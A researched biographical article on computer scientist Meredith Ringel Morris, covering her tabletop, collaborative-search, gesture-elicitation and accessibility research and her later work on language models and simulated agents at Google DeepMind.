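# Meredith Ringel Morris: career and public views, from Stanford and Microsoft Research to Google DeepMind

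## Who is Meredith Ringel Morris, and how did she make her name?

Meredith Ringel Morris is an American computer scientist who studies how people use computers, especially together. She graduated from Brown University in 2001 and earned a master's degree (2003) and a doctorate (2006) at Stanford. She joined Microsoft Research in 2006, became a senior researcher in 2013 and a principal researcher in 2016, and founded the laboratory's Ability group, which works on technology for people with disabilities. Since 2008 she has also held an affiliate post at the University of Washington. By 2022 she was at Google, and she is now a director at its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. She made her name before she worked on AI, through research on touch-sensitive tables and shared web searches and a method for designing gestures.

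Her field is human-computer interaction (HCI), the study and design of how people use computers. HCI researchers typically build a prototype and observe people using it, so their evidence comes mostly from user studies, often small ones. Computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW) is the branch of HCI that studies how groups work together through computers. Morris co-chaired its main conference, also called CSCW, in 2016. Two other conferences are important to her career: CHI, the large general conference run by the HCI interest group (SIGCHI) of the Association for Computing Machinery, and UIST, which covers new interface technology.

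HCI does not always get much respect from the rest of computer science. Morris complained of "sub-discipline bias" in a 2022 interview for the IEEE Signal Processing Society's *Industry Leaders in Signal Processing and Machine Learning*. She responds with the motto "Computer Science is people" and sees no purpose in making machines faster or more secure if they fail to meet the needs of the people using them.

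### From a summer school to Stanford

Morris's high school taught touch-typing but no programming, she told the IEEE Signal Processing Society. She first wrote code at the Pennsylvania Governor's School for the Sciences, a free summer programme at Carnegie Mellon University, before her last year of school. The programme gave her the confidence to sign up for Andy van Dam's introductory programming course at Brown, and van Dam became her undergraduate mentor.

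While still at Brown, Morris emailed Terry Winograd's laboratory at Stanford to ask for a summer job. She got one, and spent the summer of 2000 working on a system for controlling a wall-sized display with hand gestures. Winograd later supervised her doctorate. According to the CV she kept up to 2016, she then spent three summers in industry. At AT&T in 2001, she worked on ranking voicemail messages by priority. At Microsoft Research in 2002, she tried out new ways of displaying search results, under Eric Horvitz and Susan Dumais. At Mitsubishi Electric's research laboratory in 2003, she worked on tables that several people could operate at once. Her papers up to the spring of 2004 are under the name Meredith Ringel.

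### Several people, one screen

The summer at Mitsubishi contributed directly to her dissertation. Unlike an ordinary PC, which has one user, one mouse and one direction from which to view the screen, a touch-sensitive table can be used by several people at once from different sides. In *Supporting Effective Interaction with Tabletop Groupware*, Morris (2006) asked what groupware (software for groups) should do differently on such a table, including where people keep private notes when everyone can see the only screen, which way up a document should face, and what happens when two people want the same thing.

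Morris and her colleagues watched groups of two to four people disrupt each other's work at tables roughly a metre across, small enough that anyone could see what everyone else was doing. One program had a "magnet" button that turned every open document towards the person who pressed it, and people pressed it while someone else was reading. In a poetry game, players stole words from each other's poems. One player would switch all the word tiles between English and Japanese while the others were composing.

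In *Beyond "Social Protocols"*, Morris, Ryall and colleagues (2004) argued that software needed its own rules for avoiding and settling conflicts between people sharing a digital table, which designers had generally assumed good manners would handle. Two surveys in Morris's dissertation hint at why manners might not be enough. She asked 20 people how two colleagues might resolve a conflict over a paper document, and 27 people how they might resolve the same conflict over a digital document on a table. Thirteen of the 20 mentioned talking it over, compared with only five of the 27, whose popular answers were to have the computer stop one person from taking the document or make a copy. Morris suggested that people may not think of social solutions with a device this new. However, the respondents came from her own computer science laboratory, and people there may think of a software fix sooner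 than most.

Her most inventive answer was to build agreement into the commands themselves. Morris, Huang and colleagues (2006), in *Cooperative Gestures*, described interactions in which the system treats the movements of several people as one combined command. They tried the idea in CollabDraw, a program for drawing and arranging photos together, which works roughly like this:

1. Each person sits on a special chair wired to the table, a Mitsubishi device called DiamondTouch. The electrical link between chair and fingertip tells the table who is touching it, as well as where.
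2. The software matches each hand to one of six postures, such as a single finger or a flat palm. Morris trained it on 500 examples of each posture from each of four people.
3. It then checks the context. Is the hand moving? Is it near a photo? Is anyone else gesturing at the same moment?
4. If one person rubs a palm back and forth, the ink under that palm disappears. If everyone rubs at once, the whole screen clears.

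No one person can deliberately erase the group's drawing. To hand over a photo, the owner and the recipient both touch its centre. To quit the program, all the users hold hands and one of them touches the table. The table then registers a touch from every chair at that point.

Fourteen people tested CollabDraw in seven pairs. They took about 29 minutes on average to learn 15 gestures, and every pair reproduced a target drawing. Changing the thickness of one's own line required a partner's help, and eight of the 14 named that gesture among their least favourite because the action wasn't inherently cooperative. In two sessions, the pair accidentally cleared the screen because both people were erasing at the same time. One man worked out that he could use the line-thickness gesture to ruin his partner's picture. Colleagues also did not much like holding hands. Morris concluded that cooperative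 gestures suit a few rare actions that need everyone's attention or consent, and that people find them tedious for anything frequent. That seems right, although the study included only pairs who already knew each other, and its table was so small that the gestures for passing photos across it were rather pointless.

Morris received the 10-year Impact Award of the Interactive Surfaces and Spaces conference in 2016 for her tabletop work. Her CV does not name the winning paper, but it was probably published in 2006. It could be either of the two full papers she had at the January 2006 workshop on horizontal computers, the forerunner of the conference. One was on searching a photo collection as a group, and the other was on observations of people using touch tables.

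### Searching the web together

At Microsoft Research, Morris brought the same interest in groups to a much more common activity, searching the web. Browsers and search engines are designed for a person working alone. Morris surveyed 204 knowledge workers (people whose jobs consist mainly of handling information) and found that 97.1% had searched with others in at least one of the ways she asked about. They used the tools they already had, emailing links back and forth or reading web pages while on the phone to each other. They searched together to plan holidays, make expensive purchases or look up an illness in the family, and they often repeated each other's searches without knowing it.

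SearchTogether was a prototype meant to fix this for people at separate computers. Morris and Horvitz (2007) organised it around three needs.

The first was awareness. Each member's searches appear in a list under that person's photo, and anyone can click one to see the results it produced. Pages that a member has visited also carry that member's photo, along with any comments and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

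People can split the work of searching themselves by chatting in the same window, or recommend a page to someone. The software can also split the work for them. "Split search" takes the top results of one query and hands them out in turn, so that no one person gets all the best ones. "Multi-engine search" sends the same query to a different search engine for each person online.

Finally, the server stores the whole session, so a member who logs in a day later can see what the others did. The program also compiles a summary of every page that someone rated highly.

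The user study again had 14 people in seven pairs. Each pair chose something they were already planning to look into, such as a trip, and searched for 20 minutes from opposite sides of a room without speaking. They agreed that SearchTogether worked better than their usual methods, with an average rating of 4.1 on a five-point scale. Participants used the search histories often, reaching a list of results by clicking on an earlier query 88 out of 277 times. They also sent 315 chat messages.

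The automatic splitting, arguably the cleverest part of the design, went almost unused. The seven pairs made five split searches and four multi-engine searches between them. Morris and Horvitz suggested that the feature didn't suit couples and friends because it puts one person in charge, that nearly all the participants were skilled searchers who needed no help forming a query, and that the idea was new to them. People who can chat may also prefer to divide the work by talking. The study doesn't show which explanation is right. It also provides little evidence on whether SearchTogether beats email and a phone call, because nobody did the task that way for comparison. Participants rated the new tool against their memory of the old methods, and 13 of the 14 worked for the company that made it. The 20-minute session was also too short to test the value of returning to a stored search days later.

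Search Engine Watch's *Microsoft Research Unveils Three New Search Projects* (March 2008) reported that Microsoft would release SearchTogether that spring as a free add-on for Internet Explorer. A companion project, CoSearch, which Morris built with Saleema Amershi, was for people searching together on one computer. That same year, MIT Technology Review put Morris on its TR35 list of innovators under 35, with a profile titled "Searching Websites Jointly".

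### Did she found the field?

Morris describes herself in her professional biography as "widely known as the founder of the field of collaborative web search". Microsoft, then her employer, called *SearchTogether* "the first collaborative web search tool" on its page for the conference video (Morris, 2007).

The best evidence against the word "first" comes from her own paper, in which Morris and Horvitz reviewed earlier systems. C-TORI let a group query a database together, and MUSE let two people search medical records together. Neither was built for the open web, but CIRE was. Its users ran ordinary searches on their own, left comments that other members would see on the same pages, and could look through a history of every page the group had visited. That surely makes it a collaborative web search tool, though a more limited one. Other researchers had already studied schoolchildren and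 university students looking for information together. SearchTogether's contribution was to combine shared queries, ways of dividing the work and a stored session in one program for general use.

"Founder" is a looser word and holds up better, though "a founder, and probably the most visible one" would be easier to defend than "the founder". Morris did the survey that showed how common the behaviour was, built several of the systems, and wrote a book on the subject with her Microsoft colleague Jaime Teevan in 2010. The label also fits the Lasting Impact Award that UIST gave to Morris and Horvitz in 2018, which must have honoured SearchTogether, since that is the only UIST paper on her CV that the two of them wrote together. But she was probably not alone in the field for long, since she organised a series of international workshops on collaborative information retrieval, starting in 2008,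 with two other researchers, Jeremy Pickens and Gene Golovchinsky.

Morris next studied friendsourcing, which means putting a question to one's own social network, for instance in a Facebook status update, instead of using a search engine. In 2010 she, Teevan and Katrina Panovich published a survey, *What Do People Ask Their Social Networks, and Why?*, and the following year they looked at what affects the number, quality and speed of the replies. According to her CV, she also compared friends with search engines, helped to build search tools that joined in conversations on social networks, and in 2014 won a best paper award at CHI, with Jeffrey Rzeszotarski, for trying to estimate how much goodwill people use up by friendsourcing.

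### Letting users invent the gestures

CollabDraw's designers had made up its gestures, a weakness it shared with most touch systems of its day. With Jacob Wobbrock of the University of Washington and Andrew Wilson of Microsoft, Morris reversed the procedure. In gesture elicitation, the researcher shows people the effect of a command and asks them to invent the gesture that would cause it.

For *User-Defined Gestures for Surface Computing* (2009), Wobbrock, Morris and Wilson recruited 20 people from the general public, including a steelworker, a musician and a restaurant host. None had used an interactive table or an iPhone. Participants watched animations of 27 commands, such as "rotate", "delete" and "undo", shown using plain coloured shapes, and made up a one-handed and a two-handed gesture for each command. The table recorded their touches but never responded, so they got no feedback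 that could shape their gestures. The researchers collected 1,080 gestures and discarded six because the participant had been confused.

To see how far people agreed, the researchers sorted the gestures for each command into groups of identical ones and calculated a score:

A = Σ (nᵢ / n)²

Here n is the number of proposals for the command, and nᵢ is the size of each group. For moving an object a little way with two hands, the 20 proposals fell into groups of 12, 3, 3 and 2. The score is (12/20)² + (3/20)² + (3/20)² + (2/20)², or 0.36 + 0.0225 + 0.0225 + 0.01, which comes to about 0.42. This can be read as the chance that two proposals match if you pick one at random, put it back and pick again. With 20 people, the score ranges from 0.05, when every proposal is different, to 1, when they are all the same. The minimum is above zero because you might pick the same person's proposal twice.

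Agreement across all the commands averaged 0.32 for one-handed gestures and 0.28 for two-handed ones, and it fell as the commands became more abstract. The researchers then gave each command its most popular gesture. If two commands had the same one, the researchers assigned it to the command for which more people had proposed it. The final set had 48 gestures and covered 57% of those people had proposed. Four commands, including "close" and "task switch", got no gesture of their own.

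The three researchers had also written down their own gestures beforehand. Each came up with only 43.5% of the users' set, and together they reached 60.9%. Designers often gave different meanings to one, two and three fingers, but 13 of the 20 participants varied the number of fingers they used, and only two of those thought it mattered. CollabDraw had relied on counting fingers, so Morris was correcting her own earlier work as well as that of other designers.

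Experts and users think of different gestures, and a follow-up study tested more directly whether the users' gestures are better. In *Understanding Users' Preferences for Surface Gestures* (2010), Morris, Wobbrock and Wilson had 22 new people judge 81 gestures without knowing who had invented them. The participants preferred gestures that more people had come up with, whether those people were ordinary users or researchers.

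The method spread widely, and by about 2022 other researchers had cited the 2009 paper nearly 1,300 times. Morris describes herself as a co-creator of the method, which is fair for gestures on a surface. However, Wobbrock had already used the general approach to design pen strokes for entering text, and the scoring formula comes from that earlier work. Radu-Daniel Vatavu and Wobbrock proposed a replacement index in 2015, with suggested ranges for low and high agreement (discussed in Tsandilas, 2018).

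More worryingly, participants in the original study fell back on desktop habits, even though the researchers had kept every trace of Windows and the Macintosh off the tabletop. About 72% of the gestures were single-point touches or drags like those made with a mouse. Some participants tapped with two fingers as if clicking a two-button mouse, or closed a window by pressing an imaginary button in its top right corner. "I'm a child of the mouse," one of them said. In 2014 Morris and six co-authors, including Wobbrock, published an article on how to reduce this "legacy bias", the influence of old interfaces on what people propose for new ones.

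Whether it is a fault depends on what the gestures are for. A gesture borrowed from Windows may suit a touch table in a public lobby, where a stranger has to succeed at the first attempt. Another participant told Wobbrock and colleagues that anything resembling Windows "makes my life easier". But if the aim is to find out what a touch surface can do that a mouse cannot, a study that asks for people's first ideas will tend to produce gestures that imitate the mouse, and a high agreement score may only show that the participants grew up with the same software.

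Morris kept working on the problem for years. The dblp bibliography page *Meredith Ringel Morris* lists three later papers on elicitation that she wrote with Abdullah Ali and Wobbrock. Two are about running such studies online with large numbers of people. The third, *"I Am Iron Man"* (2021), is about priming, which means putting people in a certain frame of mind before asking them to invent gestures. According to its full title, priming made the gestures easier to learn and remember.

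## How did accessibility research lead her to AI?

Morris came to AI through image captions. People who post photos online rarely describe them for blind readers, but software can write the missing descriptions. When Morris and her colleagues tried such software with blind people, they found that users believed captions that were badly wrong. By 2019 she was asking where else AI would fail disabled people, and why collecting more data might not be enough to prevent those failures.

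### From shared tables to disability

Her accessibility work began with the same kind of touch table she had used for her dissertation. SIDES (2006), which she designed at Stanford with Anne Marie Piper and two colleagues, was a four-player cooperative game that helped teenagers with Asperger's syndrome practise working in a group. In her earlier studies, sharing one small table had led people to quarrel, but in SIDES it was useful because the players had to negotiate.

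Touch screens also shut some people out, since a blind person can't find a button on flat glass by feel. Shaun Kane, a University of Washington student who interned at Microsoft in 2010, worked with Morris on two solutions. Access Overlays (2011) was a set of software techniques for exploring a large touch screen without seeing it. Touchplates (2013) were cheap plastic guides laid on the screen so that a person could feel where things were. Morris's work on friendsourcing also led her toward accessibility. She lists a 2013 paper with Erin Brady and others on whether social networks are a suitable place for blind people to ask their questions.

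In 2015 Morris, Andrew Begel and Ben Wiedermann studied the difficulties of neurodiverse software engineers (those with conditions such as autism, ADHD or dyslexia). They interviewed ten technology workers and surveyed more than 800 engineers. Their paper won the best paper award at ASSETS, the main conference on computing and accessibility.

### The Ability group

Morris set up the Ability group to bring HCI and AI together in accessibility research. The group probably dates from around 2017, since she did not list it on her 2016 CV and still called it new on Microsoft Research's podcast in May 2018.

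One reason for the group was that about a billion people worldwide have a disability. Morris also expected designs for disabled people to help others, such as someone pushing a pram, who temporarily has a motor disability too. The group followed the "social model" of disability, which puts the burden on society to adapt, rather than the older medical model, which treated disabled people as ill and in need of fixing.

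Ability's sister team at Microsoft, Enable, built products, while Ability did the more basic research behind them. The two teams worked together on typing by eye. People with ALS, a disease that gradually takes away muscle control, may type by staring at one letter at a time, which produces 5 to 10 words a minute, compared with about 190 in English conversation. Enable released a keyboard for this. Ability studied the limitations of eye trackers, looked for ways to reduce typing errors, and interviewed people with ALS about what they could not express through their devices, such as humour and sarcasm. The researchers also tried adding a row of emoji keys, so that one extra keypress changed the tone of the synthetic voice and added a gasp or a growl.

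Other projects were about how people with dyslexia use search engines and how teenagers with little or no sight take selfies. Some of those teenagers put filters on photos to see them better, which surprised Morris.

Ed Cutrell was a principal researcher in the group, according to Microsoft Research's *News & features*. Martez Mott, a former intern of Morris's, was a senior researcher there when he appeared on Be My Eyes' *Rethink the Screen* (2021). Mott had come from the University of Washington, as had Kane and Cynthia Bennett, the intern who led the selfie study. Morris was herself affiliated with the university, first as an affiliate assistant professor of computer science. She became an affiliate associate professor in 2012, when she also joined the Information School, and later an affiliate professor.

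Up to 2016, her formal teaching at the university consisted of guest lectures, an undergraduate course on input and interaction (with Jacob Wobbrock), and a graduate seminar on computers and disabilities (with Richard Ladner). She also took part in DUB (short for Design, Use, Build), which connects HCI researchers across the university's departments. The post probably helped her research most through the students she met.

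Her own rank rose quickly. Already a principal researcher, she was also a research manager by May 2018. By the time Morris and Crampton (2020) gave *Our Responsibility*, a talk on disability, bias and AI, she was a senior principal researcher and research area manager. Her area, according to the IEEE Signal Processing Society, was Interaction, Accessibility, and Mixed Reality. (Mixed reality blends digital objects with a person's physical surroundings.)

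### Describing images for blind people

A screen reader speaks the text on a screen aloud, but it can describe a picture only if someone has attached a written description, called alt text. Twitter had suited blind people because it was nearly all text. Morris, Zolyomi and colleagues (2016) studied the effect of its growing number of pictures in *With most of it being pictures now, I rarely use it*. They surveyed 132 blind users and compared six months of tweets from 116 blind and 116 sighted people. The share of tweets with images or other media rose from 15.4% in January 2014 to 28.4% in June 2015. The researchers also rated 756 tweets with images, judging the picture very important to the meaning in 55.6% of them and the tweet's own words a poor caption in 61.8%.

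At the time, Twitter gave people no way to add alt text. It introduced one in March 2016, as Fortune (2016) reported, but users had to find the setting and switch it on. In *It's almost like they're trying to hide it*, Gleason, Carrington, Morris and colleagues (2019) found that only 1,144 of 1.09 million tweets with images from June 2018, or about 0.1%, had a description. In the feeds of 94 blind users, the average was 4.6%, perhaps because blind users follow people who know about the feature. Even people who had written descriptions told the researchers that they forgot, ran out of time or didn't know what to write.

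Software might write image descriptions if people won't. Developers usually judged automatic captions by asking sighted people, who could see the picture. In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (2017), MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues, including Morris, tested them with blind people instead. Six people went through 14 tweets with captions from Microsoft's software. Four of the captions were completely wrong. The researchers had warned everyone that a computer wrote the captions and would sometimes make mistakes.

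In one tweet, Hillary Clinton said she wanted to prove wrong anyone who thought that "our best days are behind us". The photo showed her walking on stage in front of a crowd, but the caption described it, with low confidence, as a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant reasoned that this would make sense if the skateboarder was an old man. Although she had said that she never retweeted a photo without being sure what it showed, and that she normally asked her daughter, she told the researchers that she would probably have retweeted this one.

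The team then ran an online experiment with 100 blind and visually impaired people to see whether different wording would make them more sceptical. Everyone got the same ten tweets and basic captions. Some heard how likely the caption was to be right ("There's an 80% chance that's a cat"), and others heard how likely it was to be wrong ("There's a 20% chance I'm wrong"). Giving these estimates in words instead of percentages made no significant difference.

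Stressing the chance of error helped a little. When a caption didn't fit its tweet, people who heard the version that stressed error trusted it less than the other group did (1.8 against 2.0 on a three-point scale) and found it less helpful for understanding the image (3.4 against 3.8 on a five-point scale). When the caption fit, they found it slightly more helpful.

The statistics make these small differences look firmer than they are. Each person rated four mismatched captions, but the researchers analysed the 400 or so ratings as if each came from a different person. The wording also depends on how well the software estimates its own accuracy. It identified an alligator on a golf course as a horse with 98% confidence, so the version meant to sound cautious gave a 2% chance of a mistake.

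A caption can be accurate and still leave out what the reader wanted to know. For *Person, Shoes, Tree. Is the Person Naked?* (2020), Abigale Stangl, Morris and Danna Gurari interviewed 28 people who were blind or had low vision. The details they wanted depended on where they came across the image, such as on a dating site, in a news story or in an online shop.

The software in these studies is long out of date. General-purpose AI models can now describe a photo at length, read out the text in it and answer follow-up questions, and blind people have been able to use them through apps such as Be My AI since 2023. Being able to ask questions partly solves the problem that Stangl, Morris and Gurari described. Misplaced trust may be harder to fix. The participants in 2017 had a clue that something was wrong, because a skateboarder made no sense next to that tweet. A better model's mistakes are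 more likely to fit the context, which gives someone who can't see the picture less reason to doubt the description.

### Where else AI might fail disabled people

Morris next looked at AI systems in general. *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* (Guo, Kamar and colleagues, 2019), which she co-authored, went through the main kinds of AI, from face recognition to chatbots, and predicted which disabilities each would handle badly. Morris raised these concerns with a wider audience of computer scientists in *AI and Accessibility* (Morris, 2019), a column that *Communications of the ACM* published in June 2020.

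AI systems learn from examples that often leave out disabled people. Speech recognition works badly for people with dysarthria, which makes speech slurred or slow, because the training recordings don't usually include them. Object recognition has mostly learned from sighted people's photos, which tend to be sharper and better framed than the ones blind people take. Guo and colleagues feared that a self-driving car whose training data included no wheelchair users might fail to avoid one.

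Even when the data include disabled people, a system may treat them as outliers. Some websites use the time a person takes on a task to tell humans from bots, and someone using a screen reader may take long enough to be mistaken for a bot. Developers can easily miss such failures if they look only at average scores. If 1% of users have a particular disability, a system that fails all of them but works perfectly for everyone else is still 99% accurate.

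Collecting more data puts privacy at risk, most of all for people with rare conditions. A common safeguard, k-anonymity, requires each record to look the same as at least k − 1 others. If k is ten and only three people in a town have a condition, whoever releases the data has to blur either the town or the condition, which makes the records less useful. People who fear exposure also have a reason to withhold their data, so the gap in the training data remains.

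Morris had seen how easily a Twitter account can reveal a disability. In the 2016 Twitter study, she and her colleagues built a statistical model that told blind users' accounts from sighted users' with 90.5% accuracy, using signs such as a default profile picture. But the study compared equal numbers of each. If one account in 200 belonged to a blind person, and the model made mistakes equally often on both groups, only about one in 22 of the accounts it labelled as blind would belong to a blind person. An insurer who used the model to reject blind applicants would mostly reject sighted people, along with some blind people.

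Morris's other concern came from the caption research. A sighted person can skip a wrong result in an image search, but a blind pedestrian may have no way of knowing that a description of the street is wrong. She argued that developers may need to require a different level of confidence before a system tells a blind user anything. She also cited a 2017 study she did with Elliot Salisbury and Ece Kamar, in which wrong captions confused blind people so much that even a sighted person's help couldn't clear up the confusion.

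Researchers had already documented the problems with speech and photos, but Guo and colleagues offered many of their other examples as hypotheses to test.

### Why more data is not enough

A more representative dataset would surely help with speech recognition, but disabled people differ from each other so much that no dataset is likely to cover them all. Trewin (2018) had argued in *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* that this variety makes disability a different problem from age, gender or race. Guo and colleagues noted that the successes in recognising deaf people's speech had so far come from custom models for particular users. Custom models may be the best approach, but disabled people then have to do extra work to use a product that everyone else can use straight away.

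Making up missing data can be worse than having none. Researchers once paid online workers to imagine what they would say if they were disabled and needed a device to speak for them. The workers came up with lines such as "Can I have some water please?", but people who use these devices also want to talk about their hobbies. Word prediction based on the made-up lines would mainly help users make basic requests faster.

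Bennett and Keyes (2019), in *What is the Point of Fairness?*, went further and rejected fairness as the main goal. Bennett, Morris's former intern, had also worked on the caption study. One of their examples is software that diagnoses autism from children's expressions and movements. It learns from children already diagnosed, but doctors are more likely to miss autism in girls and ethnic minorities, so the usual fix would be to add more of those children to the data. Bennett and Keyes argued that the software would still give doctors more power over who counts as autistic, and that an early diagnosis can expose a child to harmful treatment. They wanted researchers to aim for justice, which means asking who holds power over whom and who will get hurt.

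They are right that making a system more accurate doesn't settle whether it should exist. Their case against computer vision for blind people is weaker. They argued that it moves judgement from the person to the machine and makes surveillance seem more acceptable. The caption study supports the worry about judgement, but without computer vision, a blind person who wants to know what is in a photo often has to ask someone sighted every time. Guo and colleagues pointed out that restrictions can harm disabled people too. For example, limits on synthetic voices, meant to prevent deepfakes, might stop someone who is losing their speech from keeping a copy of their voice.

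Morris doubted that the law would keep up with the technology and put more hope in teaching computer science students about disability and bringing more disabled people into the profession. Companies still seem to have much to improve. *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there* (2025), a study of organisations that make AI products, urged them to change their launch priorities so that disabled people are considered throughout development.

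### Career honours

During this period, ACM honoured Morris for her career as a whole. It named her a Distinguished Member in 2017, a grade for people with at least 15 years of professional experience and significant achievements in computing. In 2020 she became an ACM Fellow, the society's highest membership grade, which it restricts to about 1% of members. Other members nominate candidates, and a committee chooses among them.

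In 2020, SIGCHI also elected her to its Academy, an honorary group for leaders in HCI. The selection committee considers a nominee's total contribution to the field, the new directions they have opened and their influence on others' work.

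## What has she done at Google?

Morris joined Google to lead a team that studied how people and AI can work together, and then moved into the laboratories that build its most advanced models. Much of her research at Google has been about language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which learn to produce text from huge amounts of it. She has helped to test them as writing aids for disabled people, use them to simulate people, and measure how human the models seem.

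### From responsible AI to Google DeepMind

Morris moved from Microsoft to Google between 2020, when the organisers of TWIMLfest, an online AI conference, listed her at Microsoft, and May 2022, when she spoke to the IEEE Signal Processing Society as Google's Director of People + AI Research (PAIR). Google had set up PAIR in 2017. Under Morris, its mission was to make partnerships between people and AI "productive, enjoyable, and fair", and it gave away much of its work. The People + AI Guidebook collected design methods and case studies. Know Your Data helped developers look for errors and bias in large datasets, and the Language Interpretability Tool used interactive charts to help them understand what a language model was doing.

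PAIR was part of Google's Responsible AI organisation, which came out of a crisis over the departure of Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team. Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. (She said Google fired her, and Google said she resigned.) Two months later, Google put its responsible AI teams under a single executive, Marian Croak, to stabilise them, as Grant and Bass (2021) reported in *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*.

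Morris next became a principal scientist at Google Brain, the company's main deep learning laboratory, on a team named Path to AGI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, though definitions differ, and Morris later led a paper that tried to define the term. She can't have been at Brain for more than about a year, because in April 2023 Google merged Brain with DeepMind, the London laboratory it had bought in 2014. The merger combined their researchers and computing power to build larger models.

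By September 2024 she was Director for Human-AI Interaction Research at the combined laboratory, Google DeepMind. She held that post when she argued, in a talk at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, that HCI must not become a "second class citizen" to AI. She had complained before about how computer science treats her field, but now she worked at a laboratory whose main business is building models.

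### Her position in 2026

Morris still had the same title on 29 January 2026, when she gave a lecture called *HCI for AGI* at the University of Washington (Morris, 2026). By May, CSCW (2026) was advertising her as its opening keynote speaker under a new title, Director of Post-AGI Interaction Research at Google DeepMind.

She spent that same month on a writing residency at the Paris Institute for Advanced Study, working on what she calls AI Centrism, a position between AI hype, doom and denial. The institute's profile, *Meredith Morris*, lists only the University of Washington as her affiliation and describes her as "having held" research and leadership roles at Google and Microsoft. The institute probably wrote it this way because she went to Paris as an academic, not because she had left Google.

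Morris was almost certainly still at Google DeepMind in October 2026, when she gave a keynote at the CSCW conference in Salt Lake City. The conference ran from 10 to 14 October (School of Information Sciences, *iSchool researchers present at CSCW 2026*, 2026). Stephen Prochaska, who heard the keynote, identified her as "Google DeepMind's" on 17 October and felt that she spoke partly as the face of industry (Prochaska, *Industrial Illusions*, 2026). The organisers listed her with the post-AGI title, which she probably still had, although they published it well before she spoke.

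"Post-AGI" refers to what might come after AGI, and doesn't mean that DeepMind thinks AGI is already here. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) examine how AI might develop beyond human level, whenever it gets there. They describe four possible routes to superintelligence, which they loosely define as a system more capable than large organisations of people. The routes are scaling up AGI, finding a new kind of AI, AI improving itself, and large groups of AIs achieving together what one can't. In *What comes after AGI?*, Genewein (2026) presents the subject as moving from philosophical speculation to empirical research.

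In June 2026, Google DeepMind also advertised for a *Research Scientist, Social Sciences, Post-AGI Research* to study AGI's effects on political institutions, the economy, the law and human relationships. A 2025 advertisement had listed machine consciousness and education among the topics. In its report on the 2025 advertisement, *Google DeepMind Is Hiring a 'Post-AGI' Research Scientist*, 404 Media noted critics' view that talk of AGI is useful marketing for AI companies.

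Morris's part of this is presumably how people would deal with such systems day to day. A calculation by Genewein and colleagues suggests why that might need new research. If the computing cost of a fixed AI task keeps falling fourfold each year, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. One person could then have far more AI work going on at once than anyone could read through, and today's chat windows would be a poor way to supervise it.

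### Language models as writing aids

At Google, Morris continued her accessibility research, now using language models. Steven Goodman led a 2022 study in which she and other colleagues built LaMPost, an email-writing tool for adults with dyslexia, on Google's LaMDA model. Nineteen adults with dyslexia tried it. The researchers concluded that the models of early 2022 were probably not accurate enough for these writers, who may struggle to spot mistakes in a model's output. Models have improved greatly since then.

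SpeakFaster was for people with ALS who type with their eyes, the group she had worked with at Microsoft. The user abbreviates a phrase heavily, for example to the first letter of each word, and a language model uses the conversation so far to predict the full phrase. If someone has just asked how you slept, "nvw" may mean "not very well".

Morris co-wrote the SpeakFaster paper, *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users with ALS* (2024), with many others. In a computer simulation, the system saved 57% more movements than an ordinary predictive keyboard. Nineteen people without ALS then tried it on a phone and saved about as many movements as predicted, but their typing speed changed little, perhaps because tapping a phone is already quick and reading the suggestions takes time. Typing each letter by eye takes much more effort, and two people with ALS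 who typed this way reached speeds 29% to 60% above the baselines. This is a large gain for someone who types only a few words a minute, but two people are too few to show how much most users would benefit.

### Describing pictures that AI made

Image generators produced pictures without alt text, a problem Morris had already studied on Twitter. Maitraye Das led *From Provenance to Aberrations* (2024), a study of what alt text for AI images should contain, with Morris and three others, including Morris's earlier collaborators Shaun Kane and Cynthia Bennett. They asked AI image creators and screen reader users to judge descriptions from several sources and to write their own.

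An AI image usually starts with a prompt, a written request for a picture, so its creator has already written something close to a description. But the picture may not match the prompt. If you ask for a woman playing the piano and the model gives her six fingers on one hand, the prompt won't mention the extra finger. It may also be full of style instructions that mean little to a listener.

In the study's title, "provenance" means where an image came from, and "aberrations" means errors like the extra finger. Guidelines for describing photographs have little reason to cover either, and the researchers suggested extending accessibility guidelines to suit AI images. They also saw creators as well placed to write the descriptions. Creators have the knowledge to do this, but on Twitter even people who knew how to add alt text often forgot to.

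Since then, general-purpose AI models have learned to both make and describe images, so there is little technical reason left for an AI image to lack alt text. In 2025 the IPTC, which sets standards for the information stored inside news photos, added fields for the prompt and the AI system behind an image. These help with provenance if software fills them in and screen readers can find them. Aberrations are harder to address, since a model that draws a sixth finger by mistake may also leave it out of the description.

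### A town of simulated people

Joon Sung Park, then a doctoral student at Stanford, led *Generative Agents* (2023), one of the best-known papers Morris has worked on. It describes a small town, a little like the game The Sims, with 25 inhabitants controlled by a language model. Morris was the fourth of its six authors. She had also worked with Park on *Social Simulacra* (2022), in which a language model simulated the members of a planned online community so that its designer could see how people might misbehave there. The project fit with her doctoral research, in which she had seen people take words from each other's poems.

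A language model doesn't remember earlier events unless they are in the text it receives, and two days of village life would have been too much text for the model the team used, an early version of ChatGPT. The researchers' solution was to keep a diary for each character, in plain English, of everything the character saw and did. When the character had to act, the software gave each entry a score:

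score = recency + importance + relevance

The software scores each entry in a character's memory by adding its recency, importance and relevance, each of which runs from 0 to 1. Recency falls with the time since the software last used the entry. The language model rates importance, giving brushing one's teeth a low rating and a break-up a high one. Relevance measures how close the entry's meaning is to the current situation. If a character is deciding what to do this evening, yesterday's party invitation might score 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.4, and a cup of coffee a minute ago might score 1.0 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2. The software passes the highest-scoring entries to the model, which writes what the character does next.

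However, a diary of events alone didn't produce good judgement. When a student called Klaus was asked whom he would most like to spend an hour with, he chose a neighbour from his dormitory because they passed each other so often. The researchers therefore added reflection. After enough important events, the software prompts the model to list questions the recent entries raise and draw conclusions from them, then adds the conclusions to the diary. Klaus's diary then recorded that he cared about research, and he chose Maria, who did too.

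The third part was planning. Without it, Klaus would have lunch at noon, at 12:30 and again at one o'clock, because lunch was believable at each of those times. The software has the model draft a rough plan for each day and break it into smaller and smaller steps. The character can change the plan if something happens.

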